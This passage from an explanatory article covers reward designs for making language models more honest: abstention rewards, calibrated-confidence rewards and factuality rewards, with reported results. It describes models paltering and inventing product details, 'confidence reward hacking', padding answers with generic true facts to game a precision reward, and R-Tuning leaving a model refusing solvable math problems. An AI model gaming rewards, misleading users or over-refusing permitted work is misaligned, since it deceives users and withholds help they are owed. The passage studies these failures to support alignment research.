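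| Category | Increase, shop | Increase, 100 assistants | Increase, politics | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric (fluent text without substance) | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% | 0.18 |
| Paltering (true statements that mislead) | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% | 0.11 |
| Weasel words (vague wording that avoids commitment) | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% | 0.03 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% | 0.18 |

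The figures for weasel words are the least convincing. The judge's instructions listed "might" and "could" as examples, so the judge could label an honest hedge a weasel word. Human raters barely agreed on what qualified. In the shop, weasel words were associated with slightly worse purchases before training and had no significant effect afterward, while the harm associated with paltering nearly doubled.

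The index has weaknesses too. It allows only "true" and "false" claims, so it has no place for "I don't know", and it is undefined for a model that makes the same claim about every product. GPT-4o scored 0.987 on the prompts for 100 assistants, close to complete indifference, but the researchers calculated this score only from cases where the product or service had a known flaw. An honest model would recognize and disclose the flaw every time, leaving no variation from which to calculate a correlation. A score near 1 is therefore weak evidence of indifference in this setting.

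The results for missing features show that rewarding immediate satisfaction can teach a small model to invent product details. These results don't depend on the index or on a definition of weasel words. Commercial preference training also uses other rewards, so the size of the effect may be very different there.

### A separate reward for abstaining

Developers also train models on questions whose answers software can check. The reward then doesn't depend on a rater's impressions, but if it only separates right from wrong, it encourages guessing, as tests graded that way do. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that refusals often drop sharply after such training and that models attempt far more questions.

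Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave abstention its own reward:

- a right answer earns 1
- an abstention earns 0
- a wrong answer earns −1

The training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If it samples two answers, one that abstains and one that is wrong, a reward of −1 for everything except a right answer gives both the same score, and the model learns nothing from the pair. With the three rewards, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer scores −1. The average is −0.5, so training makes the abstention more likely and the wrong answer less likely.

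The same abstention can fall below average on an easier question. If a group contains three right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is 0.4, so training makes abstaining less likely. An abstention scores above average only when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The reward therefore adapts to what the model knows without anyone labeling the questions in advance.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and supplied search results with each question. These are its results on CRAG's test questions:

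| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
| Reward for right or wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Separate reward for abstaining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

With a separate reward for abstaining, the model gave about 4 fewer right answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than with the right-or-wrong reward. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time.

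The reward for abstaining also sets how sure the model should be before it answers. If abstaining earns a points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above (1 + a)/2. The researchers tried three values:

| Reward for abstaining | Chance of being right needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
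| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, but their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also values an abstention at 0. If an abstention is worth half a point in the score, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores higher, with 51.6 points to 49.2. The experiment therefore can't identify the best reward for every use, and a developer has to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

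### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could instead always answer and state how sure it is. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning teaches a model to match its wording to its own consistency. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, rewarded a model for matching its stated confidence to whether its answers were right:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are.

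Suppose a model's best guess is that Penwick was born in 1893, and this guess has a 40% chance of being right. The table shows the reward the model gets for stating different levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | −0.09 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | −0.20 |

Stating 40%, the true chance of being right, gives the highest average reward. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the best confidence to state is p, which gives an average reward of p². Because p² rises with p, choosing the answer most likely to be right also gives the highest average reward.

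Developers can easily lose this property, for example by counting the squared term twice. A guess with an honest stated confidence of 40% then earns 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% earns 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can occur when models train on real sets of questions. If the software treats an abstention as a wrong answer, the model could get the same reward by declining questions it has a fair chance of answering correctly.

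Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed. An answer can be scored at every threshold t from 0 to 1, with the model counted as abstaining wherever t is above its stated confidence. If each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), the average score is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. The model doesn't need to know the threshold in advance, because stating its honest confidence is the best strategy at every threshold.

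Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that came with several paragraphs of text. For some questions, the text lacked the information needed to answer. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
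| Reward for right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward including confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On questions like those in training, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On six other tests, the calibration error was still about 21 percentage points. The model's stated confidence is therefore less reliable on unfamiliar subjects than the main result suggests.

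A model can also have low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. On the first test, the trained model's confidence separated them only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.69.

### Rewards for long answers

When a model is trained to write long answers, the reward usually comes from software that checks each claim, as FActScore does. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model can exploit a reward for factual precision by writing a short answer with a few safe facts, or by adding true statements that don't answer the question.

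In one early experiment, a user asked, "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said details about his work were not readily available, and then gave many facts about immigration law. The reply was detailed and factually precise, but most of it would have fit any immigration attorney.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, therefore combined three terms:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

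F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the reward depends on detail and on the judge's preference.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of these terms and tested it on six sets of prompts. They used GPT-4o to compare its answers with the original model's.

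| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weighted lightly | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weighted heavily | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

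The second reward looks best on precision and detail alone, but its answers scored lowest when GPT-4o judged them. The researchers read these answers and found general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding GPT-4o's preference to the reward largely solved this problem, unless the weight on detail was too high.

Rewarding precision alone increased the number of supported claims in this comparison, although the researchers also report that it could make answers much shorter. The "+ 1" in the first term may partly explain the increase. It gives an answer with one true claim a score of 0.5 and an answer with 50 true claims 0.98, so even the precision term slightly favors detail.

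The study didn't include human ratings, because checking long answers by hand is expensive. The judge's preference may also bring back the bias toward confident answers that affects human raters and reward models. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a similar approach, combining its factuality reward with rewards for general quality and format and a penalty for length.

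A simpler reward gives an answer 1 point if nothing in it contradicts the web pages that the software retrieved, and 0 otherwise. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used this rule to train Qwen3 8B. The share of false claims in the model's long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same. Its score on a test of general helpfulness fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for a model rewarded for the share of its claims that were supported.

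On its own, this rule would give full marks to an empty answer. The training also penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior, which probably explains why it kept giving detailed answers. The researchers also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

The rule can fail to penalize invented details about obscure subjects. An invented objection in Penwick's fourth chapter would receive the full reward if no web page described the chapter, because nothing would contradict it. The researchers left out training questions for which they found fewer than three web pages, so the model had little practice with poorly documented subjects. Requiring support for each claim would fix this, but it would also penalize true details that the web doesn't mention.

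*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) describes a reward for image questions that penalizes wrong answers more heavily when people are worse at checking them. In a blinded study, people found the remaining errors easier to verify. Such a reward could partly offset the advantage that convincing made-up answers have in preference training.

### When a model abstains too much

Training a model to abstain can make it withhold answers that it could have given. The *TruthRL* study tested R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to reply "I don't know" to every training question that it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. After this training on CRAG's factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91.3% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and answered only 2.4% correctly, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with three rewards abstained on 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

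After R-Tuning, the model also abstained on problems it had been able to solve. Abstention probably doesn't explain the whole drop in accuracy, because fine-tuning on right answers, with no examples of abstaining, also reduced accuracy on the math problems, to 16.3%. Much of the drop may therefore come from fine-tuning on a narrow set of factual questions.

Even a well-designed reward can make a model give fewer right answers. Across four tests without search results, the three-value reward reduced Qwen2.5 7B's average share of right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%, and of wrong answers from 61.4% to 12.9%. Some of the lost right answers were probably lucky guesses, which a user could not have told apart from the wrong ones.

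A developer can check whether a model is withholding knowledge by testing it with and without the option to abstain, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the trained model gave far fewer wrong answers when it could abstain and kept most of its original accuracy when it had to guess. The training had mainly changed how the model decided whether to answer, so a user who wanted a guess could still ask for one.

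Like the AA-Omniscience rule, the three-value reward gives no credit for partial information. If the grader accepts only a full date of birth, a model that can get only the year right would learn not to give it.
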